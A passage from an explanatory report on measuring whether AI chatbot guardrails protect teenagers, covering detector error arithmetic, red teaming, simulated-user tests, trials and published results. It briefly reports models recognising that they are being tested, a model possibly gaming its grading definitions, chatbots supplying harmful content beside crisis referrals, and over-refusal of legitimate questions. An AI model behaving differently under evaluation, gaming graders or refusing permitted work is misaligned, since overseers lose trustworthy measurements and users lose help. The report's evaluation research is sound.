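Dialect can cause guardrails to flag harmless text or to miss sensitive requests. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at almost every setting. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), an emotion detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% on text with few features of the dialect to 60% on text with many. Tools that scan messages for distress could have the same problem. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that writing in dialect made language models less likely to refuse a request, apparently because they became worse at recognising sensitive topics. A teenager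 who writes in dialect could therefore face more false alarms from a detector and weaker protection from a chatbot.

Some apparent bias comes from how researchers build their tests. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group they named, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false flags involved slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. That imbalance explains much of the gap, but people do use reclaimed slurs, and the model would still wrongly flag them. Differences between groups in how often hate was missed mostly persisted in the matched sentences.

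Equal treatment also has a mathematical limit. A false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless messages that a detector flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that ties this rate to three other quantities:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of messages that are harmful, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of harmful messages the detector misses. Suppose a self-harm detector catches 80% of real cases in two groups, and 80% of its flags are correct in both. If 20% of the first group's messages and 5% of the second's are real cases, the false-positive rate must be 5% for the first group and about 1% for the second. The company can equalise these rates only by letting the share of cases caught or the share of correct flags differ between the groups,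 so it has to decide which inequality does the least damage.

### Excluding minors altogether

After testing Meta AI, Common Sense Media concluded that no teenager should use it until Meta fixes its basic safety failures. Excluding teenagers avoids the difficulty of judging individual questions, but it would affect many people. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

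Since late 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Paige Collings writes in a June 2026 article on Techdirt's *age verification* page that young people lost access to their accounts overnight. To enforce such a ban, platforms must work out who is under 16, so adults may have to prove their age too.

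The UN Human Rights Committee says that generic bans on particular sites and systems are incompatible with free expression. Age limits leave the service open to adults, so this doesn't settle whether they are acceptable. It is more useful to ask whether a restricted version would protect teenagers well enough. OpenAI offered one in August 2026, with study tools, break reminders and a rule against encouraging emotional dependence. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) argues that teenagers should have access to AI, with protections suited to their stage of development. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer access, and Common Sense Media found that most of the product's safeguards failed. The case for excluding teenagers becomes much stronger if a restricted version can't be made to protect them well enough.

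### Does protecting children justify broad restrictions?

Supporters of broad restriction can point out that a needless refusal usually means a teenager has to look elsewhere, whereas a dangerous reply about self-harm could contribute to a death. Teenagers may not recognise manipulation, and a company can't reliably tell which of them are in danger. On this view, it makes sense to restrict first and relax the rules once companies have shown that their products are safe.

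A broad restriction can block legitimate questions and still let harmful content through. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI engaged with eating-disorder behaviour and sexual content while refusing legitimate questions about friendships and growing up. Refusals can also cause harm, because a teenager who can't ask a mainstream chatbot about contraception may ask one with no safeguards, or ask nobody.

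Privacy and free-expression groups go further. Hancock (2025), in *Privacy is For the Children (Too)*, argues that age verification will not keep children safe and will restrict both adults and young people. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*, objects that a US bill meant to protect young people's privacy would require companies to collect more data.

A company that doesn't know users' ages has to give everyone the same product, which is a problem for these groups' position. Adult settings would remove protections designed for children, while teenage settings would restrict every adult, which is hard to defend on free-expression grounds. A rough estimate of age, with an optional check for adults who want fewer limits, avoids both outcomes, and companies would collect fewer documents than under a law requiring ID from everyone. The privacy objection is strongest against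 such a law, especially if it also lets companies keep the documents.

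## What would show that a guardrail works?

A crisis detector that reads teenagers' private messages is much easier to justify if it prevents harm. To show that it does, the homework company has to answer the three questions raised earlier: whether the control functions, whether exposure to harm falls and whether harm falls. Another link belongs between the first two, because an accurate detector can still trigger a cold, scripted reply that drives the student away. The full chain of evidence has four links:

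1. The component is accurate.
2. The whole product behaves better: after an alarm, the chatbot gives a safer reply and keeps doing so as the conversation goes on.
3. Users meet less harm, on other apps as well as this one.
4. Fewer people are hurt.

Each link calls for different methods.

| Link | Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate component | Benchmark (a fixed set of test examples) | Error rates on those examples | Error rates on messages unlike them |
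| Better product | Red teaming | That a particular failure is possible | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Better product | Simulated users | How replies change during a conversation | How real teenagers would react |
| Less harm met | Before-and-after comparison with a control group | Whether harm fell more among users who got the guardrail | The guardrail's effect, if the groups would have diverged anyway |
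| Less harm met, sometimes fewer people hurt | Staged or randomised rollout | Whether the guardrail caused a difference | Effects on very rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |
| Fewer people hurt | Incident data | That an injury happened, and perhaps how | How many injuries the guardrail prevented |
| All four | Outside audit | Whether the company's figures and methods are sound | Anything the company never recorded |

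### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company runs 10,000 test conversations, representative of the ones students have, and clinicians find no dangerous replies. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tests may have missed failures by luck. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, so that is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

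In a service with a million conversations a day, a rate of 3/10,000 means 300 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't show that. The company would need three million tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to published benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass them all 59.4% of the time, so a clean result on a benchmark of this size does not rule out rare failures.

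These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a chatbot that handles one variant well will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the company's 10,000 tests were 25 variants each of 400 prompts, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 2,900 independent tests. The upper bound would rise to roughly 1,000 failures a day.

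Unrepresentative tests are a worse problem, because running more of them doesn't help. If students write in slang that the tests leave out, even ten million tests without a failure don't show how often the guardrail fails on slang. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

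Clark and colleagues describe how Oak National Academy could check the moderator for Aila, its lesson-planning assistant, before launch against lessons that its curriculum experts had already assessed for sensitive content. Few companies have such a ready-made set of human judgements, and Oak still needed users' own lessons later.

Red teamers search for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. A dangerous reply that they can reproduce proves that the chatbot can fail. An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret, because the attackers may have lacked skill. Kaur recommends a positive control, running the same kind of attack on a model known to have the fault. Suppose such attacks succeed 90% of the time against faulty models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One failed attack on the homework chatbot then divides the odds that it is faulty by nine. If the attacks succeeded 90%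 and 85% of the time, a failed attack would cut the odds by only a third. If a tester sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, the messages together count as one attack in this calculation.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a million conversations would give these results:

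- 1,000 are dangerous, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,990 of them.

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are correct. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take more than 900 hours. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make nearly half the alarms correct.

On a test set split evenly between dangerous and harmless conversations, 99% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation tool, warns that such balanced tests are a poor guide to how many false flags moderators will see when harm is rare. A company should therefore state how common it expects danger to be and calculate the share of correct alarms at that rate.

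Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that in fraud detection, more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a check before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. For the homework chatbot, showing a crisis line to a student who is fine does little harm, but messaging the student's parents could do a lot. The company could set a higher threshold for contacting parents.

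The same arithmetic limits algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies of these algorithms in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The algorithms had a specificity of 91% to 95%, but only 6% to 17% of the people they labelled high-risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The researchers estimated that this share would be about 0.1% in a population where suicide is very rare. They concluded that the algorithms were not accurate enough for screening.

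Recognising a message about self-harm is easier than predicting what someone will do, so a chatbot's detector may do better than a tool that predicts suicide. But a company that claims to predict suicide needs to say over what period. In a model of patients who have recently left psychiatric care, *Suicide risk assessment* estimates about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year, but at least 4,600 over a single day, because fewer deaths occur in a shorter period.

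### Simulated teenagers and replayed conversations

Testing the whole product requires conversations, because the chatbot's reply affects what the student says next. Researchers can't ethically ask hundreds of suicidal teenagers to try an untested chatbot, so they often use another language model to play the teenager.

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test with 12 clinicians, who wrote 106 scenarios and described what a safe chatbot would do in each. When the chatbot offers help, the software copies the conversation so that the simulated teenager accepts in one copy and declines in the other. The copies are identical up to that point, so later differences mostly reflect the teenager's response. The researchers also ran the scenarios with and without a system instruction stating that the user was a teenager, which is close to testing a guardrail by itself.

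The method has limitations. The software copies a conversation only once the chatbot offers help, so a chatbot that never does is left out of that comparison. Mock and colleagues tested models through developers' interfaces, not the consumer apps teenagers use. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments, which is encouraging but based on few conversations. The conversations also stopped after at most 20 exchanges. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, notes that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and argues that researchers should check short tests against longer ones.

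A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A good score is less reassuring when the model can spot the test, although this ability doesn't prove that it behaves differently during one.

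OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid this problem by replaying real conversations. They took de-identified chats with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted the bad replies. The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later rose or fell by at least half. In its worst error for GPT-5.4, it predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for a fault whose actual rate was 35.2.

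Replays suit the homework company because it can run the same conversations with the guardrail on and off before releasing it to students. But a replay produces only the next reply, so it can't show whether a student would calm down, argue or leave. Replays will also probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations, and a new product has no conversations to replay.

### Comparing users with and without the guardrail

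After release, the company could compare the rate of harmful replies before and after it switches the guardrail on. This is weak evidence because other things may change over the same period, such as students' stress during exams, the system instructions, and the topics in the news. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the system instructions may explain some of this.

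A control group helps separate a guardrail's effect from other changes. Suppose the share of conversations with a harmful reply falls from 0.20% to 0.12% in schools that get the guardrail, and from 0.20% to 0.15% in similar schools that don't. The guardrail's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 0.03 percentage points, not 0.08. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the guardrail.

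Random assignment makes that assumption much safer, because chance alone decides who gets the guardrail. The trial still has to be large enough. Suppose the guardrail halves the share of conversations with a harmful reply, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The company wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance that a useless guardrail appears to make a difference. The number of conversations needed in each arm is:

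n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.001, n is about 23,500 conversations per arm. The result would then depend on roughly 47 harmful conversations in one arm and 24 in the other.

This calculation assumes that every conversation is independent, but a student in crisis may have several bad ones. If the company randomises students who have ten conversations each, and the correlation between one student's conversations is 0.1, the trial would need about 44,700 conversations per arm after the earlier correction. Randomising whole schools would keep classmates from comparing two versions of the chatbot, but would usually require an even larger trial.

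Students who leave can make a guardrail look better than it is. Suppose dangerous replies on the homework chatbot fall from 40 to 20 a week, but some students move to a companion app that gives them 30. The company would record a fall of half, but the students would see 50 dangerous replies a week instead of 40. The trial should count every student in the group they started in, including those who left, and ask them what else they use. It should also measure harm per student, because if the guardrail makes students start more new chats, the rate per conversation can fall even though each student sees as many dangerous replies as before.

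The company should keep the same model throughout the trial, or at least replace it for both groups at once. The result may not hold for the next version of the model.

### When the grader is also a model

Having clinicians read 47,000 conversations is expensive, so companies often use a language model to judge which replies are harmful. When harm is rare, the model's false alarms can outnumber the harmful replies it catches. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 0.2% of replies are harmful, the model flags about 2.18% of all replies. If the guardrail halves the true rate to 0.1%, the model still flags about 2.09%. To detect this smaller difference, the trial would need about 423,000 conversations per arm instead of 23,500.

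Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the score. Applied to harmful replies, their formula is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, (0.0218 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) gives the true 0.2%. But the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones. If it estimated the specificity at 98.5% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be nearly 0.8%, and at 97.5% it would be below zero, which is impossible. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 safe replies labelled by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrections become unstable when this human-labelled sample is small.

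A practical alternative is for clinicians to review every reply the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. Reviewing the flagged replies removes false alarms, and the random sample gives some idea of what the grader misses. The grader should also be separate from the guardrail's detector. Otherwise, a message that the detector can't recognise will also be counted as harmless in the trial.

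### Is it fair to withhold a protection?

In a randomised trial, some students use the chatbot without the new guardrail, and a few of them may be in crisis. Withholding the guardrail would be hard to defend if there were already good evidence that it worked, but there often isn't, and a guardrail can itself do harm. Morrin notes that chatbots often refuse abruptly when suicide comes up, and that psychotherapy research links imposed endings to worse outcomes. This doesn't prove that the refusals are harmful, but the company can't assume that students who get a new guardrail are better off.

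The company can make a trial fairer by choosing a suitable comparison. It shouldn't switch off all crisis protection for anyone, but it can compare the current crisis reply with a new one. If it can't launch a guardrail in every school at once, it can choose the order by lottery. Every school eventually gets the guardrail, and those still waiting serve as the control group.

Eslamimehr describes safeguards for live tests of new prompts on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Clinical experts reviewed each new prompt before any user encountered it. Software checked every version for safety violations and flattery, and a version that did worse on these checks couldn't become the standard. The chatbot was also monitored in real time and automatically returned to the old version if it handled crises less well. An independent ethics board reviewed the study and classed it as exempt.

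A trial that assigns 15-year-olds to different crisis replies needs stricter review, and the researchers should decide in advance when they would stop it early. Requiring a parent's signed consent protects children, but it may exclude teenagers who hide their distress from their parents, and these teenagers are among those who most need the guardrail.

### Measuring injuries

A fall in dangerous replies is only indirect evidence of a fall in injuries. Spittal and colleagues use yearly rates of 1.5% for self-harm and 0.01% for suicide in the general population. At those rates, and with the same formula as before, a year-long trial would need about 98,000 people per arm to detect a 10% fall in self-harm and about 15 million per arm to detect a 10% fall in suicide. Only the largest services have that many users, and they would need health records to count the outcomes.

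Researchers can instead measure things that happen sooner. Morrin suggests asking people after a chat how certain they feel about their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, then following up on their sleep, behaviour and whether they used the support offered. Researchers can't get this information from a transcript, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

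*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 2,302 people in the UK. The trial showed that most people followed a chatbot's advice without their well-being improving, which conversation logs alone would not have revealed.

The timing of the follow-up matters too. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 adults who used role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week. Groups that started with problems such as depression or loneliness felt some relief while using the companions, but in some cases their depressive symptoms worsened after they stopped. A study that ended after the first week would have missed this. The study had no randomised control group, so it can't show that the companions caused the decline.

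Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but judging how common those harms are also requires knowing how many people used the product. If a company receives 10 serious complaints from one million users, and a year later 15 from three million, the number of complaints has risen but the rate has halved. Even the rate is unreliable if families have become more likely to complain. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link these to health records with consent. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little evidence so far on whether particular design features cause emotional harm across a population, and lists the lack of incident reports and independent testing among the obstacles to learning more.

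### Researcher access and outside audit

The company that sells a guardrail usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. An outside auditor can rerun the tests, check the calculations and look for results the company left out. To do this, the auditor needs records of which users had which version. The auditor also needs a random sample of conversations that the detector didn't flag, to look for missed crises.

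This access is harder to arrange for chatbots than for social media, where researchers can at least collect public posts. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders may have to ask users to donate theirs. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, also warns against relying on companies' goodwill. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives researchers a legal route to platforms' data.

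Public data can fill part of the gap. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The replays predicted the rates of bad behaviour in OpenAI's recent models to within a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to be useful for finding common faults, but too rough to show whether a guardrail has halved a harm. About 67% of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so they are also poorly suited to studying a crisis that develops over a school term.

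Teenagers' conversations about self-harm are extremely sensitive, so researchers should be able to study them without being given copies. The company could remove names, keep the data in a secure system and let approved researchers analyse it there. To be independent, the researchers also need the right to publish results the company dislikes.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition that requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for Aila would not cover the homework chatbot. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed adopting the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

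The homework company's main claim might be that its chatbot is acceptably safe for students aged 13 to 17 who are doing schoolwork. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the detector recognises signs of crisis and that replies stay safe in long conversations. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of how the evidence supports it. The company would also list defeaters, which are facts that would undo a claim. One defeater might be that students use slang missing from the tests. The company would then have to test the slang, narrow the claim or admit that the problem remains.

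*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example about an AI coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case in the example is that RobotCorp could argue convincingly that the agent is safe to deploy once it has added certain controls and produced the missing evidence. That is enough for a decision about funding the work, but it is not an argument that the agent is safe to deploy yet.

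The main danger is that a company decides to release a product and then writes an argument to justify the decision. A well-organised document can also make weak evidence look strong, so someone independent should look for flaws in the argument. The company must also keep the safety case up to date. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates that cover model updates, and the homework company could use one to mark which claims to retest when the underlying model changes.

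### A minimum evidence file for one guardrail

A small company may not be able to produce a full safety case, but it can keep a short file on each guardrail. Developers often don't publish even basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one measure of harm reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. The file below, which uses the self-harm detector as its example, gives less detail on test results than Kaur's own reporting template but also covers what happens to users.

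| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The harm, the age group, the languages and the exact product version |
| Plan | The main outcome, the smallest worthwhile effect and the pass mark, all dated before testing began |
| Detector accuracy | Crises caught and missed, harmless messages flagged, and the expected share of correct alarms in real use, for each language and age group |
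| Product tests | The number of independent conversations, their length, the number of failures and the 95% upper bound |
| Red teaming | The number of separate attacks, what they found, and how often the same methods succeed against a model known to have the fault |
| Grading | Who or what judged the replies, and how often clinicians agreed on a random sample |
| Effect in use | Harmful replies per student with and without the guardrail, the margin of error, and how many students left |
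| Costs | Legitimate questions blocked, false alerts sent to parents, and private conversations read by staff |
| Harm to people | Follow-up of students' well-being, and serious incidents alongside the number of users |
| Outside check | Who did it, who paid, what data they saw and whether they could publish freely |
| Expiry | The changes to the model, instructions or users that require new tests |

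Before launch, the company will usually have to mark the entries on effect in use and harm to people as "not measured". It should still keep them in the file, with a date by which it expects results.

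## What have the measurements shown so far?

Companies and researchers have published many results on whether guardrail components are accurate and whether they improve product behaviour. There is much less evidence on whether people encounter less harm, and hardly any on whether fewer people get hurt. The most useful studies compare a product with and without a guardrail, or run the same test on many products.

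### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and successful behaviour is reinforced. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

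Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

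Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot released the two models 99 days apart, so at the average pace of improvement, 9.5 points is about 16 days of progress. That probably understates the delay, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain. Still, the filter clearly affected the score much less than three months of general training did.

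Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. Constantin also reports 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, and all four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. A larger test could produce the same scores only if the number of tasks were a multiple of 21 or in the hundreds. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the jump from 7 tasks to 17.

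Filtering seems better suited to specific knowledge, such as the biology material in *Deep Ignorance*, than to hacking. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one, so a model that gets better at coding tends to get better at hacking too. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, which had probably learned a good deal about software security, so a filter applied from the beginning might have done more.

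Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight model to extend the limits of AI hacking ability, and argued that K3.1 Pro stayed behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested this independently. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three simulated networks built for practising attacks, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that open models were still roughly as far behind closed ones as in July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months, but that openly available hacking ability had increased.

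So Moonshot may have met its aim and still released a more dangerous model than its last one. When general ability is rising quickly, comparing a filtered model only with its unfiltered version makes the filter look more protective than it is. Developers should also report the absolute score, as Moonshot did, and how much of the ability returns after someone retrains the model on the missing material. The second figure is especially important for open-weight models because refusals offer little protection if filtering fails. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out hacking tasks.

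### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

OpenAI has published more figures than most companies on how its chatbot handles distress. In October 2025 it announced 65% to 80% fewer substandard replies, an estimate that was based on real use and combined several kinds of conversation. OpenAI also had clinicians rate more than 1,800 replies and ran automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

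| Conversation | Fall in substandard replies, estimated from real use | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | From 77% to 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | From 27% to 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | From 50% to 97% |

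All three methods show improvement, which is more convincing than a result from any one of them alone, but the size of the improvement varies. In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%.

Part of the gap may arise because clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good reply to teach the model and to track its progress. The model may have learned to meet those definitions better than it learned to write replies a psychiatrist would consider good.

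Results for a single subject also depend on the test used. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for replies to users who express an intention to harm themselves rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. Failures therefore fell by about 47%, compared with 61% in the self-harm test in the table. The score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this is well above chance, but the clinicians still disagreed on roughly one reply in four. A company can't sensibly claim that 99% of its replies are safe when experts disagree this often about what a safe reply is.

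The estimate from real use is the closest of the three to what users experience, but the hardest to check. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week, but the conversations are so rare that small changes in how OpenAI detects them could noticeably change the result. The comparison also has no control group and doesn't include how often the new model refused harmless requests, which over-refusal studies measure.

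In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next, also raised safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI again did not give the starting rate.

The company checked for two side effects. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note that a student had talked about suicide could affect later conversations.

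Most such tests focus on emergencies. In September 2026, OpenAI released a benchmark that covers a wider range of conversations, including ones about everyday stress and caring for someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026). The benchmark is open, so outsiders can use it to check the company's results.

### Independent tests of simulated crises

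The largest independent test so far broadly supports the claim that chatbots have improved. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 artificial users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours to look for, and automated judges scored the conversations.

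Newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Models from different developers improved, so the improvement probably isn't an artifact of one company's tests. The newer models still vary widely, and a product company that chose one on price alone could end up with a rate near 36%.

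The remaining failures tended to occur when the user presented a crisis as a practical task. A chatbot that would refuse to encourage suicide might still help write a farewell note, or a story whose details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots increasingly recommended support and supplied the harmful material in the same reply. Such a reply would pass a test that only checked for a hotline number.

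Transluce also compared the models that developers rent to other companies with the versions inside consumer apps. The apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help. This suggests that most of the improvement came from how developers trained the models, and that the extra controls in the apps contributed little in these conversations. A company that builds a homework chatbot on a rented model would therefore get much of the protection but would need to add its own crisis banner.

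The study's users were simulated, and many represented difficult edge cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong. Transluce could test the oldest models only through an API because the apps no longer offered them. The apps may have had safeguards that the test missed. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real use to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce published its transcripts and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so other researchers can examine how that cooperation worked.

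### Tests with teenage accounts

Unlike Transluce, Common Sense Media set out to test protections for teenagers, and it has done so repeatedly since OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In its first assessment of ChatGPT after that, it found better crisis detection and replies that took more account of age, but concluded that teenagers should not use the chatbot for emotional support.

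A wider assessment, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), followed in November 2025 and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Testers used teenage accounts with the available protections switched on. The assessment found that the chatbots handled single messages reasonably well but did worse in long conversations. It also found that they missed warning signs of conditions that had received less attention than suicide, such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Developers had apparently improved most on suicide, the problem that had brought them the most criticism.

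The best-designed of these tests examined ChatGPT for Teens, the set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. In July and early August, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested how ChatGPT handled teenagers. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, using more than 4,000 prompts in total.

Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed and some results got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers considered necessary, and it scored below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms.

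That result seems to conflict with the study by Nepal and colleagues, in which every chatbot recommended outside help. The results probably differ because Nepal and colleagues used scripts that called for a referral from the start, while the Institute tested a range of mental health conditions, where the need for help can be harder to spot. The student who writes "I could disappear and nobody would notice" is closer to the cases the Institute tested.

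The Institute also found a possible explanation for the missing parental alerts. Accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts, but new accounts did not, so the system may rely more on accumulated history than on the severity of a single message. If so, a test with new accounts would underestimate how well the alerts work for a teenager who has confided in ChatGPT all term, though it would still correctly show that a teenager who opens an account during a crisis has little protection.

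Age prediction did no better. The testers registered some accounts as adults and used them for many days. None switched to the teenage settings, even after the user claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The Institute did not report how many accounts it used, so the error rate is unknown, but the test shows that the system can fail to respond even when a user states their age.

Both rounds used the same prompts, so the testers couldn't make the second round harder by choosing new questions. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the teenage protections from the effects of any other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that summer. Running the prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have provided a control group. The Institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, though it keeps editorial control of its results.

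Even perfect parental alerts would protect only children whose parents had linked an account. The Youth AI Safety Institute argues in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls do not help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. A fair trial of parental alerts should therefore count every family offered them, including those who never set them up.

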